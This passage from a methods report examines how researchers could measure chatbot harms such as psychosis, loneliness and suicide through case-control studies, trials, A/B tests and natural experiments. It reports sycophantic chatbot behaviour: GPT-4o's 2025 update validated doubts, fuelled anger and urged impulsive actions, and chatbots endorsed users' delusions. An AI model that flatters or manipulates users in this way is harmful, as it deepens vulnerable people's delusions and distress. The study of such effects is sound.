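A case-control study would add the missing data on unharmed users. It would compare the chat logs of people who had become psychotic (the cases) with those of similar people who had not (the controls). The cases should be all the chatbot users among new psychosis patients at a group of hospitals, whether or not anyone blamed the chatbot.

Each control should match a case on age, sex, psychiatric history, the model they used, and the months they used it. Matching on total use would hide any harm that a chatbot does by keeping people up talking to it, so researchers could match on the first month's use instead. They would then compare messages from before the case's first symptoms. People who don't know which users became ill would code the logs.

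As an invented example, suppose there are 300 matched pairs and the exposure is a chatbot repeatedly endorsing implausible beliefs. In 60 pairs only the case had this exposure, and in 30 pairs only the control did. The other 210 pairs, in which both or neither had it, do not affect the estimate:

odds ratio = 60 / 30 = 2

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. New psychosis is rare, so the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, and the exposure would be associated with roughly double the risk.

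Even this result could be due to confounding, because people in the early stages of psychosis express more strange beliefs for a chatbot to endorse. A better study would compare users from the moment they first raised a similar idea, such as that a secret message was meant for them, and test whether those who got agreement did worse than those who got a skeptical reply.

Replaying users' messages could make that comparison stronger. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get agreement once and doubt the next time. Researchers could replay each user's message a hundred times to estimate how likely agreement was, then compare users who had the same chance of getting agreement but received different replies. Which of these users got agreement would have been random, much as in a randomized trial. A single reply probably has a small effect, so the study would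 need very many users. It would also need the original model with the same instructions and memory, which only the company has. The gap between GPT-4o's original and replayed answers suggests how misleading a replay by outside researchers could be.

Comparable logs would also be difficult to get. People who believe a chatbot harmed them have a reason to donate their conversations, while unharmed users have little to gain from sharing theirs, and those who agree may have the least to hide. Some patients are too ill to give valid consent. A company could reduce the bias by inviting a random sample of its users, but it would have to reveal how many refused and let outsiders choose the cases.

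The logs also contain private details about people who never agreed to share them, such as the user's friends and relatives. For *DelusionEval*, software replaced names and other identifiers, and eight researchers then checked the chosen passages by hand. They could not reliably do the same for longer histories, which are needed to study slow changes. Morrin and colleagues propose asking patients to donate their logs and linking these to health records in a secure research facility, with names kept separate. Companies and families may hesitate to share logs during lawsuits such as the Raines', because the logs can be used as evidence.

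## Randomized trials of everyday chatbot use

Chat logs show what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm, but not how those people would have fared with different replies. A randomized trial can show this for groups. If researchers assign chatbots at random, the groups will on average be alike in earlier illness, loneliness and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the assignment. Researchers have run several such trials with ordinary users and mostly found small effects on their social lives, or none. The trials were far too small to measure any effect on suicide.

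### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial, run jointly by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarizes the trial's design. Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject the participant liked.

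The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four, even though people and chatbots behaved differently across conditions.

This result rules out large differences between the conditions, but not small ones. Cohen's d expresses an effect as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.22. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, but it could still miss a d of 0.05.

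The trial's better-known result is that participants who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. This comparison was not randomized, because participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Lonelier people may simply have talked more, as the trial's critics argued with their example of Jonny. The associations were also small, according to Guingrich and Graziano. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, who co-wrote the study, has cautioned against reading too much into the link with heavier use. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

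Longer studies, in which nobody assigned the amount of chatbot use, have found the same association without resolving what causes it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But intensive use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being at the second. The link was indirect, through use at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as well-being, so people whose lives had got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. 404 Media describes another year-long study, of more than 2,000 people, that linked chatbot use with loneliness.

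*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that the MIT and OpenAI trial also had no group that abstained from chatbots. Across all the conditions, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialized slightly less. ChatGPT may have caused both changes, one or neither, since loneliness and socializing also vary with the season and for other ordinary reasons. A company can use the trial to judge whether to expect more loneliness from voice than from text, but not whether people would be better off without ChatGPT.

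### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and registered their analysis plans in advance. They gave GPT-4o different instructions to create each version of the chatbot. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any affirming language from its replies. Some studies also included a challenging version that offered counterarguments.

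| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Support wanted from a close person or from AI | People wanted more emotional support (d = 0.77) and esteem support (d = 0.64) from a close person |
| 2 | 391 | One conversation with sycophantic or neutral AI | Sycophantic AI gave more emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73) |
| 3 | 592 | One conversation with sycophantic or neutral AI | After sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to be understood by someone close (d = 0.18) and felt they had already talked enough (d = 0.26) |
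| 4 | 1,364 | Three weeks with sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Compared with neutral AI, sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction with social interactions (d = 0.20) and narrowed people's preference for human over AI advice (d = 0.19) |
| 5 | 500 | Short conversations with all three versions | 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic version |

In the three-week study, people had 12 conversations about situations in which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The sycophantic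 group did not spend less time with other people.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the study's four primary outcomes, sycophancy changed people's preference for AI advice but had no significant effect on how well they felt others understood them, their intellectual humility or how favorably they rated themselves against others. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had planned to measure it and corrected for multiple comparisons. Another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the result.

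This study included a group without AI, but Ruan and colleagues note that its main estimates compare sycophantic with neutral AI. The group without AI took only the first and last surveys, and the researchers list social satisfaction among the measures they collected in between. The published difference therefore doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot, or whether the neutral one made them more satisfied. It is still evidence about whether a developer could have chosen a better design, because the two groups differed only in how the chatbot behaved.

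### A companion app against word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

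After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, but the difference was gone by day 21. It is hard to say whether this stronger wish was good or bad, since it could lead someone to call a friend or just make them feel the lack of company.

With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.45, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The effect on satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues reported in the sycophancy study was less than half that size. This trial would most likely not have detected such an effect, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

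People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano suggest this may be a cause for concern, but these participants mostly thought the effect was positive. The finding is also a correlation within the Replika group, and people who like a chatbot may be inclined both to see it as humanlike and to think it is good for them.

Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued with the app, compared with 62 percent of the word-game players. This is evidence against the idea that a companion app easily hooks anyone who tries it, but we can't infer much from it about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

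Other trials compared chatbots with different alternatives. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which first-year students who texted another student became less lonely, while chatting with a supportive chatbot worked no better than keeping a journal. An experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared a companion with a general assistant and with one that could help only with unit conversion, basic arithmetic and grammar. The companion could do better than the limited assistant just because people find 15 minutes of such tasks boring.

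### What a trial assigns

People assigned to the same chatbot can have very different conversations, as the example of the therapist and the troll showed. Fresh and Shin write a conversation in which the chatbot speaks first as

C = (A₀, R₁, A₁, R₂, ..., A_T)

where each A is a message from the chatbot and each R is a message from the user. The chatbot's messages depend on what both sides have written so far and on its "policy", which includes its hidden instructions, its training and how randomly it chooses words. The user's messages depend on the same history and on what kind of person the user is. Researchers can randomize the policy, but the user and the chatbot produce the conversation together.

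A simple trial measures only one of the possible "effects of a conversation", the effect of being assigned to a policy, which is called the intention-to-treat effect:

average outcome of everyone assigned to policy 1 − average outcome of everyone assigned to policy 0

This is the right number for a company to use when deciding which instructions to give its chatbot, if its users resemble the participants, but it doesn't measure the effect of receiving an affirming reply or of having a long conversation full of them.

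Comparing participants in a randomized trial by the conversations they ended up having would reintroduce confounding. Suppose 200 people use the same chatbot, which has no effect on anyone. Half are in a crisis and rate their well-being at 4 out of 7, while the other half rate it at 6. People in a crisis ask for more reassurance, so 80 of those 100 have heavily affirming conversations, compared with 20 of the others. Average well-being is then 4.4 after heavily affirming conversations and 5.6 after other conversations. Affirmation would appear to lower well-being by 1.2 points, even though it had no effect.

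Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a feature by dividing the effect of the assignment on an outcome by the change it made to that feature. Suppose the sycophantic instructions raised the share of affirming replies from 30 to 80 percent (invented percentages) and lowered satisfaction by 0.19 points. Going from no affirming replies to all affirming replies would then lower satisfaction by 0.19 / 0.5 = 0.38 points. This calculation assumes that the instructions changed satisfaction only by changing how often the chatbot affirmed people. In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot also gave more self-focused advice, which could have independently affected people's relationships.

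Fresh and Shin note that people's own statements can change their later beliefs. A chatbot that draws out hopeless messages might therefore harm users by leading them to believe what they have written, even if its own replies are harmless when read alone.

A trial could get closer to the effect of a single reply by randomizing at a chosen moment in the conversation. For example, when a user first mentions a plan to quit a job, the trial could randomly assign the chatbot to agree or raise a doubt. The two groups would be alike up to that message, so the difference between them would be the effect of that reply and of everything it led the user and the chatbot to write afterward.

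### How large a trial of suicide would have to be

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot raises the suicide rate by half, from 14 per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the US rate, to 21. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

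where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. Since both rates are tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00035 / 0.00007² ≈ 560,000

The trial would have to follow about 1.12 million people for a year, and its result would depend on comparing roughly 78 deaths in one arm with 118 in the other. Smaller effects require much larger trials, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

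| Rise in the suicide rate | Rate with the chatbot, per 100,000 a year | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 28 | about 170,000 |
| 50 percent | 21 | about 560,000 |
| 25 percent | 17.5 | about 2 million |
| 10 percent | 15.4 | about 12 million |

These figures assume that everyone follows their assignment. If half the people assigned to avoid chatbots used one anyway, with the same effect on them, the suicide rate in that arm would be 17.5 instead of 14. Detecting the same 50 percent rise would then take about 2.5 million people in each arm. A four-week trial would have a thirteenth as many deaths as a year-long one, and would need over 7 million people in each arm even with perfect compliance.

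At the same base rate, we would expect about 0.01 suicides among the 981 participants in the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial. Researchers would have to run nearly a hundred such trials to expect one suicide, so a single trial without one is no evidence of safety.

A trial would need fewer participants if it recruited people at higher risk. If the base rate were ten times as high, at 140 per 100,000, detecting a 50 percent rise would take about 56,000 people in each arm. But these are the people researchers would be most reluctant to expose to a chatbot they suspect of doing harm.

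### What a loneliness score can stand in for

Because deaths are rare, trials measure outcomes that change more often, such as loneliness. Loneliness is unpleasant in itself, so a chatbot that increased it would do harm even if nobody died. A dependence score may also help predict who would suffer if a company withdrew a chatbot.

Either score is much harder to use as a substitute for measuring suicide or psychosis. Lonely people die by suicide more often, but researchers would also have to know that a chatbot's effect on loneliness reflects its whole effect on suicide. A chatbot could make a user less lonely while persuading them not to tell a therapist about their suicidal thoughts, and the loneliness score would show only the improvement. A dependence score can instead overstate harm, because someone may come to rely on a chatbot that is helping them through a bad year.

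A rare but severe harm can also have little effect on a trial's average. Suppose a chatbot sends 1 user in 10,000 into a severe crisis, worsening that person's score by three standard deviations, and has no effect on anyone else. The average would change by 0.0003 standard deviations, and detecting that change would take about 174 million people in each group. At the same rate, 900 million users would have 90,000 crises. Researchers looking for rare harms should therefore count severe deteriorations as well as compare averages, though a trial with a few hundred people in each group would probably contain none of these crises.

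These scores also miss some slow changes. Ruan and colleagues argue that someone who talks to a chatbot instead of people might not feel lonely in the short term, but could gradually become worse at connecting with others. A three-week trial would be too short to show this.

### Who takes part and what researchers can assign

The sycophancy studies and the Replika trial recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they provide no evidence about children. Guingrich and Graziano accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 95 percent for earlier work on the site, which probably excluded many people whose lives are in disorder. For security reasons, they also asked Replika users not to disclose sensitive information, so anyone who complied would have avoided some of the conversations that worry clinicians most.

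Both teams looked for greater effects among vulnerable people and found none. Guingrich and Graziano used loneliness, self-esteem, mental health conditions and similar traits to identify a more vulnerable group of 31 Replika users. But these people were vulnerable only compared with the other participants, and a group of 31 is too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Ibrahim and colleagues had a larger sample and found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties. Neither result can be extended to people with psychosis.

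Trials of mental health products also tend to leave out the people at greatest risk. ReachMD reports on a trial that assigned 995 distressed university students to an AI program, face-to-face therapy or a control group. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower in the AI group than in the therapy group. This is evidence that an AI program can help distressed students, but the benefit might not carry over to a general chatbot or to someone in an acute crisis. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, participants had only mild to moderate distress, and the program, Kai, included structured exercises and could refer people to a human when necessary.

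Participants also use chatbots far less than the people in the worst cases. The 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged just over 300 messages each, whereas the 19 logs of delusional conversations contained an average of about 20,600 messages per person. The sycophancy study limited each conversation to 20 turns and erased the chatbot's memory afterward, so a shared delusion had little chance to build up over weeks.

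People who drop out of a trial can bias its results if they left because of the chatbot. About 15 percent of participants dropped out of the Replika trial, and Guingrich and Graziano analyzed only those who finished. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16 percent of participants in their AI groups and used a statistical method to account for the missing answers. The method works if those answers can be predicted from the data the researchers have, but it would miss a sudden crisis that made someone stop replying.

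An ethics board at Stanford approved the sycophancy studies, where the likely harm was mild and the chatbots behaved much as many ordinary ones already do. No board should approve a trial that assigns suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide. Researchers can instead leave some participants with the chatbot they already use and give others a version designed to be safer. Nobody gets a worse chatbot than before, and the difference between the groups measures the harm that the safer design avoids.

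Requiring a group to give up chatbots raises its own ethical problem, because some people may rely on them for support. Researchers could instead offer a randomly chosen group a reward for using chatbots less, and let anyone return to their usual use at any time. The trial would still give a fair estimate of the offer's effect, even though the amount of use was not randomized. It would need more participants than a trial that forbade chatbots, because many people would ignore the offer.

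### Whether companies' own experiments could fill the gap

Software companies routinely run A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product. A company with 900 million weekly users could run a far larger trial than any university could. If it split 1 percent of its users equally between two versions and followed them for a year, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 16 percent difference in suicides, assuming the US base rate. The smallest difference it could detect with the same probability would be about 1.6 percent if it followed all its users for a year, and about 66 percent if it followed 1 percent of them for four weeks.

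A company's test of one chatbot version against another could show whether a new model is safer than the old one, but not whether either is safer than using no chatbot. To count deaths, the company would also have to link accounts to death records, because a user who stops logging in may have died, recovered or moved to a rival chatbot.

It would be easier to count conversations that show suicidal intent. At OpenAI's published rate of 0.15 percent of users a week, a company could detect a 5 percent relative change in one week with about 4.3 million people in each group. But as with OpenAI's weekly counts, a rise might only mean that more people were confiding in the chatbot. A warmer version could therefore look more dangerous than a colder one that people in despair had stopped talking to. The company could avoid much of this bias by sending a random sample of each group a brief survey,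 outside the chatbot, about recent self-harm, if similar people in each group replied.

A company that judges the chatbot versions it tests by popularity could choose the more harmful one. Most people in the fifth sycophancy study preferred the sycophantic chatbot, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Measures such as user ratings or time in the app could be higher for the sycophantic chatbot for the same reasons.

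Companies could make their tests useful to outsiders by publishing the plan beforehand and the results afterward, whatever they were. The best time to run a test is probably during the release of a safety update. If a company already plans to release an update gradually, it can randomly choose who gets it first and compare users with and without the update until everyone has it. Delaying an update to run an experiment would be harder to justify, unless the company had real doubts about whether the new version was better.

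## Withdrawn models and age bans as natural experiments

Outside researchers can't randomly assign millions of people to different chatbots, but companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot on a known date. This can create a natural experiment, in which something outside users' control changes exposure for some people but not others. Because users' mental health cannot explain when these changes happen, they have an advantage over the clinical cases that clustered after GPT-4o's release in 2024, when chatbot use was also growing.

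### Four changes and who they affected

| Date | What changed | Who was affected | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24–29, 2025 | OpenAI released a more sycophantic GPT-4o, then withdrew it | ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people | The same users before and after |
| August 7–12, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which then returned for paying users | Free users lost GPT-4o for good, most paying users for a few days | Paying users, or organizations that got GPT-5 later |
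| October 29 – November 25, 2025 | Character.AI limited and then ended open-ended chat for under-18s | About 2 million people | Users just over 18 |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The 0.1 percent of users who still chose it each day | Organizations that kept it until April 3 |

The sycophantic version was fully in place for about three days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the update had made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. An earlier A/B test had mainly shown that users liked the update. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*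 reports that free users got the old version back before paying users.

Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ChatGPT accounts lost GPT-4o as soon as they received GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to all paying users by August 12. OpenAI's *Model release notes* show that GPT-5 reached free users and most paying ones before it reached the Enterprise and Edu plans, which serve companies and universities.

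OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. Business and education customers kept the model in customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers never lost access to it.

Character.AI announced its ban after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit before ending their open-ended chat by November 25. Under-18s made up about 10 percent of the service's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

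### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series follows one population before and after a change. In its simplest form, researchers fit this equation to weekly data:

outcome in week t = a + b × t + c × D

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing weekly trend, and D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The estimated effect is c, the jump that the trend does not explain. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change.

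The April update suits this design in one respect, because OpenAI reversed it. If crises rose after the release and fell after the reversal, few other events could explain both changes. But the update was live for only three days, which is very little time for a delusion to develop, and a crisis that began that weekend might not reach a hospital until weeks later. ChatGPT also gained a memory feature that month, which could have affected the number of crises.

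The August change lasted longer for free users, but it altered many things at once. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested some of these changes by giving GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models the same scripted messages in 14 emotional scenarios. All three models averaged 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.2 against 8.4) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.3 against 9.7). An automated tool did the scoring, and GPT-5-mini is the smallest member of the GPT-5 family. Still, a fall in crises after August could have come from better crisis detection, less sycophancy or something else in the new model. Comparing crises before and after the change would also measure GPT-4o against its replacement, not against having no chatbot.

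### Difference-in-differences

To allow for other events, researchers can subtract the change in an unaffected group:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose monthly emergency visits for self-harm rose from 60 to 66 per 100,000 among free ChatGPT users after August 2025, and from 40 to 42 among paying users. The estimated effect of losing GPT-4o would be 6 − 2 = 4 extra visits per 100,000 a month.

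This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but they might have changed by the same percentage instead. Visits among paying users rose by 5 percent, and the same percentage rise among free users would have taken their visits from 60 to 63. The estimate would then be 3 extra visits instead of 4. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months, but that doesn't prove they would have kept doing so.

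*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this design on Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and estimated the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it (an intention-to-treat effect).

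The ChatGPT comparisons are harder to interpret. A free user who missed GPT-4o could buy a subscription to get it back, which would move some of the most attached people into the comparison group. Researchers could avoid this by classifying users by the plan they had on August 6. Enterprise and Edu users got GPT-5 later, but many may also have had personal accounts that changed immediately. Many Edu users are students, whose stress may rise at the start of a term for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

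### Comparing users just under and just over 18

Character.AI's ban allows a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months is much like someone aged 18 years and 1 month, except that only the older one may chat freely. If self-harm rates changed abruptly at 18 after the ban, the ban might explain it.

The design assumes that nothing else relevant changes at 18 and that people can't choose their side of the cutoff. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Around 18, many people leave school, move away from home or transfer to adult mental health services. OpenAI had introduced age prediction for under-18s in most markets by January 2026, so ChatGPT may have started treating 17-year-olds differently at about the same time as the ban. Researchers could partly address this by comparing the jump at 18 after the ban with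 the jump before it. This would remove the effects of leaving school, but not the effects of a policy introduced in the same months as the ban.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, describes the service's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age. Character.AI also judged age partly by the type of character a person chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. It may therefore have blocked some adults who chose characters popular with teenagers, and missed some teenagers.

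Researchers should use the birth dates in medical records, not the ages users gave or the company guessed. People just under and just over 18 would then be comparable, but the measured effect of the ban would be diluted. If 5 percent of the older group used the chats and 2 percent of the younger group still did, the ban would have changed the behavior of only 3 people in 100. An effect on those three would look about 33 times smaller when averaged over all 100.

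The design also estimates the effect only for people close to 18, many of whom would regain access within months. We would learn little from it about 13-year-olds.

### Switching and the shock of loss

All three designs measure what happens when a company withdraws a chatbot, which is not simply the reverse of what happens when someone starts using one.

Some users replace a chatbot they can no longer use. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model before its retirement. Teenagers who lost access to Character.AI could turn to another companion app, possibly one with fewer safeguards. If most people switched to something equally harmful, the number of crises would not fall, even if Character.AI had caused many of them.

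Losing a chatbot can also be distressing in itself. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, reports anguish among some heavy users as the ban took effect. Suppose a chatbot slowly isolates someone over a year, and losing it causes two weeks of acute distress. Researchers who studied only those two weeks would find that removal did harm, though they might find a benefit if they studied the following year. A lasting rise in distress would be better evidence that the chatbot had been helping. Advance notice obscures these patterns, because people may become upset or switch to another chatbot before the official date.

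### Reddit posts after 19 disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026), the broadest study of such losses, collected 30 cases in which a company altered or ended an AI companion that people were already using. The cases include GPT-4o's removal, Character.AI's restrictions on minors and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Nineteen had a clear date and enough Reddit activity for statistical analysis.

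The researchers gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums about these products, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. They used software to classify each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a list of grief-related words to measure how emotionally intense and how positive the language was. They fitted an interrupted time series model to all 19 events together and adjusted for wider changes in mood using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

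| Type of expression | Immediate change in the odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |

The emotional intensity of grief-related language also rose. The interval for the change in suicidal thoughts includes zero, though a rise is considerably more likely than a fall under the model. If 2 percent of posts had shown suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5 percent rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2 percent, or 2 more posts in every 1,000.

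Suicidal expression rose more when a company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model, than when it only changed the quality of the replies. The difference in odds was 46 percent, with an interval of roughly 10 to 91 percent. Loneliness rose more when a company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. These comparisons rest on only 19 events, and companies did not choose at random which users got help.

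The study is good evidence that forum posts become more distressed when companies disrupt these products, but weaker evidence about individuals. Upset people may post more, and others may visit a forum only to complain, so the share of distressed posts could rise even if no regular member felt worse. The classifier for suicidal thoughts was trained on posts from a forum for suicidal people and might misclassify a post mourning a "dead" chatbot. For most kinds of disruption, the researchers included an event only if there was evidence of a negative reaction, which probably made the average response look larger.

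The model also gives each event a single starting date, but Character.AI's ban took four weeks from announcement to cutoff. The 14-day window is too short to show whether people were better off months later. Do and colleagues caution that they measured public expression, not clinical outcomes.

A limited search found no study linking any of these changes to clinical outcomes such as hospital admissions or deaths, but it was not thorough enough to rule one out. This is especially true for chatbot outages, which could also serve as natural experiments because they are sudden and unplanned.

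### Web searches and suicide deaths

An earlier paper, *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024), examined a different online risk, websites that promote suicide. It compared monthly US Google searches for these sites from 2010 to 2021 with monthly suicides among people aged 10 to 24 and 25 to 64, covering about 434,000 deaths.

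Their lagged model compared searches in one month with deaths in the same month and each of the next three. The lag helps establish the order of events, since deaths in June cannot have caused searches in May. It doesn't remove confounding, because a recession or a celebrity's death could increase searches first and suicides later.

Among adults, the risk of suicide one month after searches reached 9 per 10 million was 1.10 times the risk after a month with no searches (95 percent interval 1.03 to 1.16). The abstract gives this figure for one method of suicide, but the results section gives it for all adult suicides. Among young people, the researchers found no significant association between searches and total suicides, though deaths by some methods rose with searches and deaths by another fell.

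The researchers then tried a second model, which removed each series' own patterns over time before comparing them. The results were nearly the opposite of the main model's, with no association for adults at any lag but a positive one for total deaths among young people in the same month. This may be because the models handled long-term changes differently. The main model adjusted for the season, but US suicide rates were also rising over these years, and two series that both rise over time can appear related when they are not.

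Searches for general terms about suicide did not show the same pattern, and most of their significant associations with deaths were negative. This is some evidence that searches for the websites did not merely reflect more despair in the population. But Google does not reveal who searched, so nobody knows whether anyone who died had visited the sites.

Kelsall and colleagues also removed four sharp peaks in searches, which coincided with events such as a news article and new laws. This was sensible, since publicity might affect suicides directly, but it left only gradual changes to study. Model withdrawals and age bans have clearer dates. To apply the lagged method to them, researchers would need weekly figures on chatbot use in each region, so they could compare regions where use fell sharply with regions where it hardly changed.

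### Would an effect be visible in national deaths?

Suppose that 10 percent of the people who die by suicide in the United States used a product that raised their risk by 20 percent. The share of all suicides due to the product would be

0.10 × (1.20 − 1) / 1.20 = 0.017, or 1.7 percent

The country has about 940 suicides a week, so the product would account for about 16 of them, or more than 800 a year. But chance alone typically moves a weekly count of 940 up or down by about 31, the square root of 940, so a fall of 16 in the week after the product's withdrawal would not stand out. The fall would have to be about 86 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of standing out in a single week, and the product would have to multiply its users' risk more than elevenfold to cause a fall that large.

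With about 60 weeks of data before the withdrawal and 60 after, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 16 a week, if nothing else changed. But the US suicide rate rose from 10.7 per 100,000 in 2001 to 14.1 in 2021, an average of 1.4 percent a year. At that pace, the average weekly count would rise by about 15 between the two periods, offsetting nearly all of the fall. An interrupted time series can allow for the trend, but estimating the trend from the same data would require about four times as many weeks, or more than four years on each side.

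The real changes would be even harder to detect. If three days of the sycophantic GPT-4o had raised deaths by 1.7 percent, that would have added about 7 deaths to roughly 400. GPT-4o had few users left when it was retired. If they made up 0.1 percent of those who died and the model raised their risk by 20 percent, its withdrawal would prevent about 8 deaths a year. A six-hour outage of the product in the example would prevent less than one death.

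A benefit could be just as hard to detect. If the product instead lowered its users' risk by 20 percent, withdrawing it would lead to about 24 more suicides a week, which is less than the usual variation of 31. An unchanged national count after a withdrawal would therefore be weak evidence that the product had neither harmed nor helped anyone.

Counting only the deaths of people who had used the product would help far more than waiting. There would be about 94 such deaths a week, with a typical variation of 10. Researchers could then detect the same fall of 16 with about six weeks of data before the withdrawal and six weeks after. They would have to identify the users before the withdrawal and keep following those who moved to another chatbot.

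## A laboratory trial of chatbot help against the internet alone

Some feared harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help, have no victims to count, unlike suicides and psychotic episodes, which leave records. For these harms, researchers measure uplift, the ability that a chatbot adds. They choose a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to cause the harm, give some people a chatbot and others only the internet, and compare how many succeed.

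### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together formed a simplified model of how a laboratory makes a virus. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

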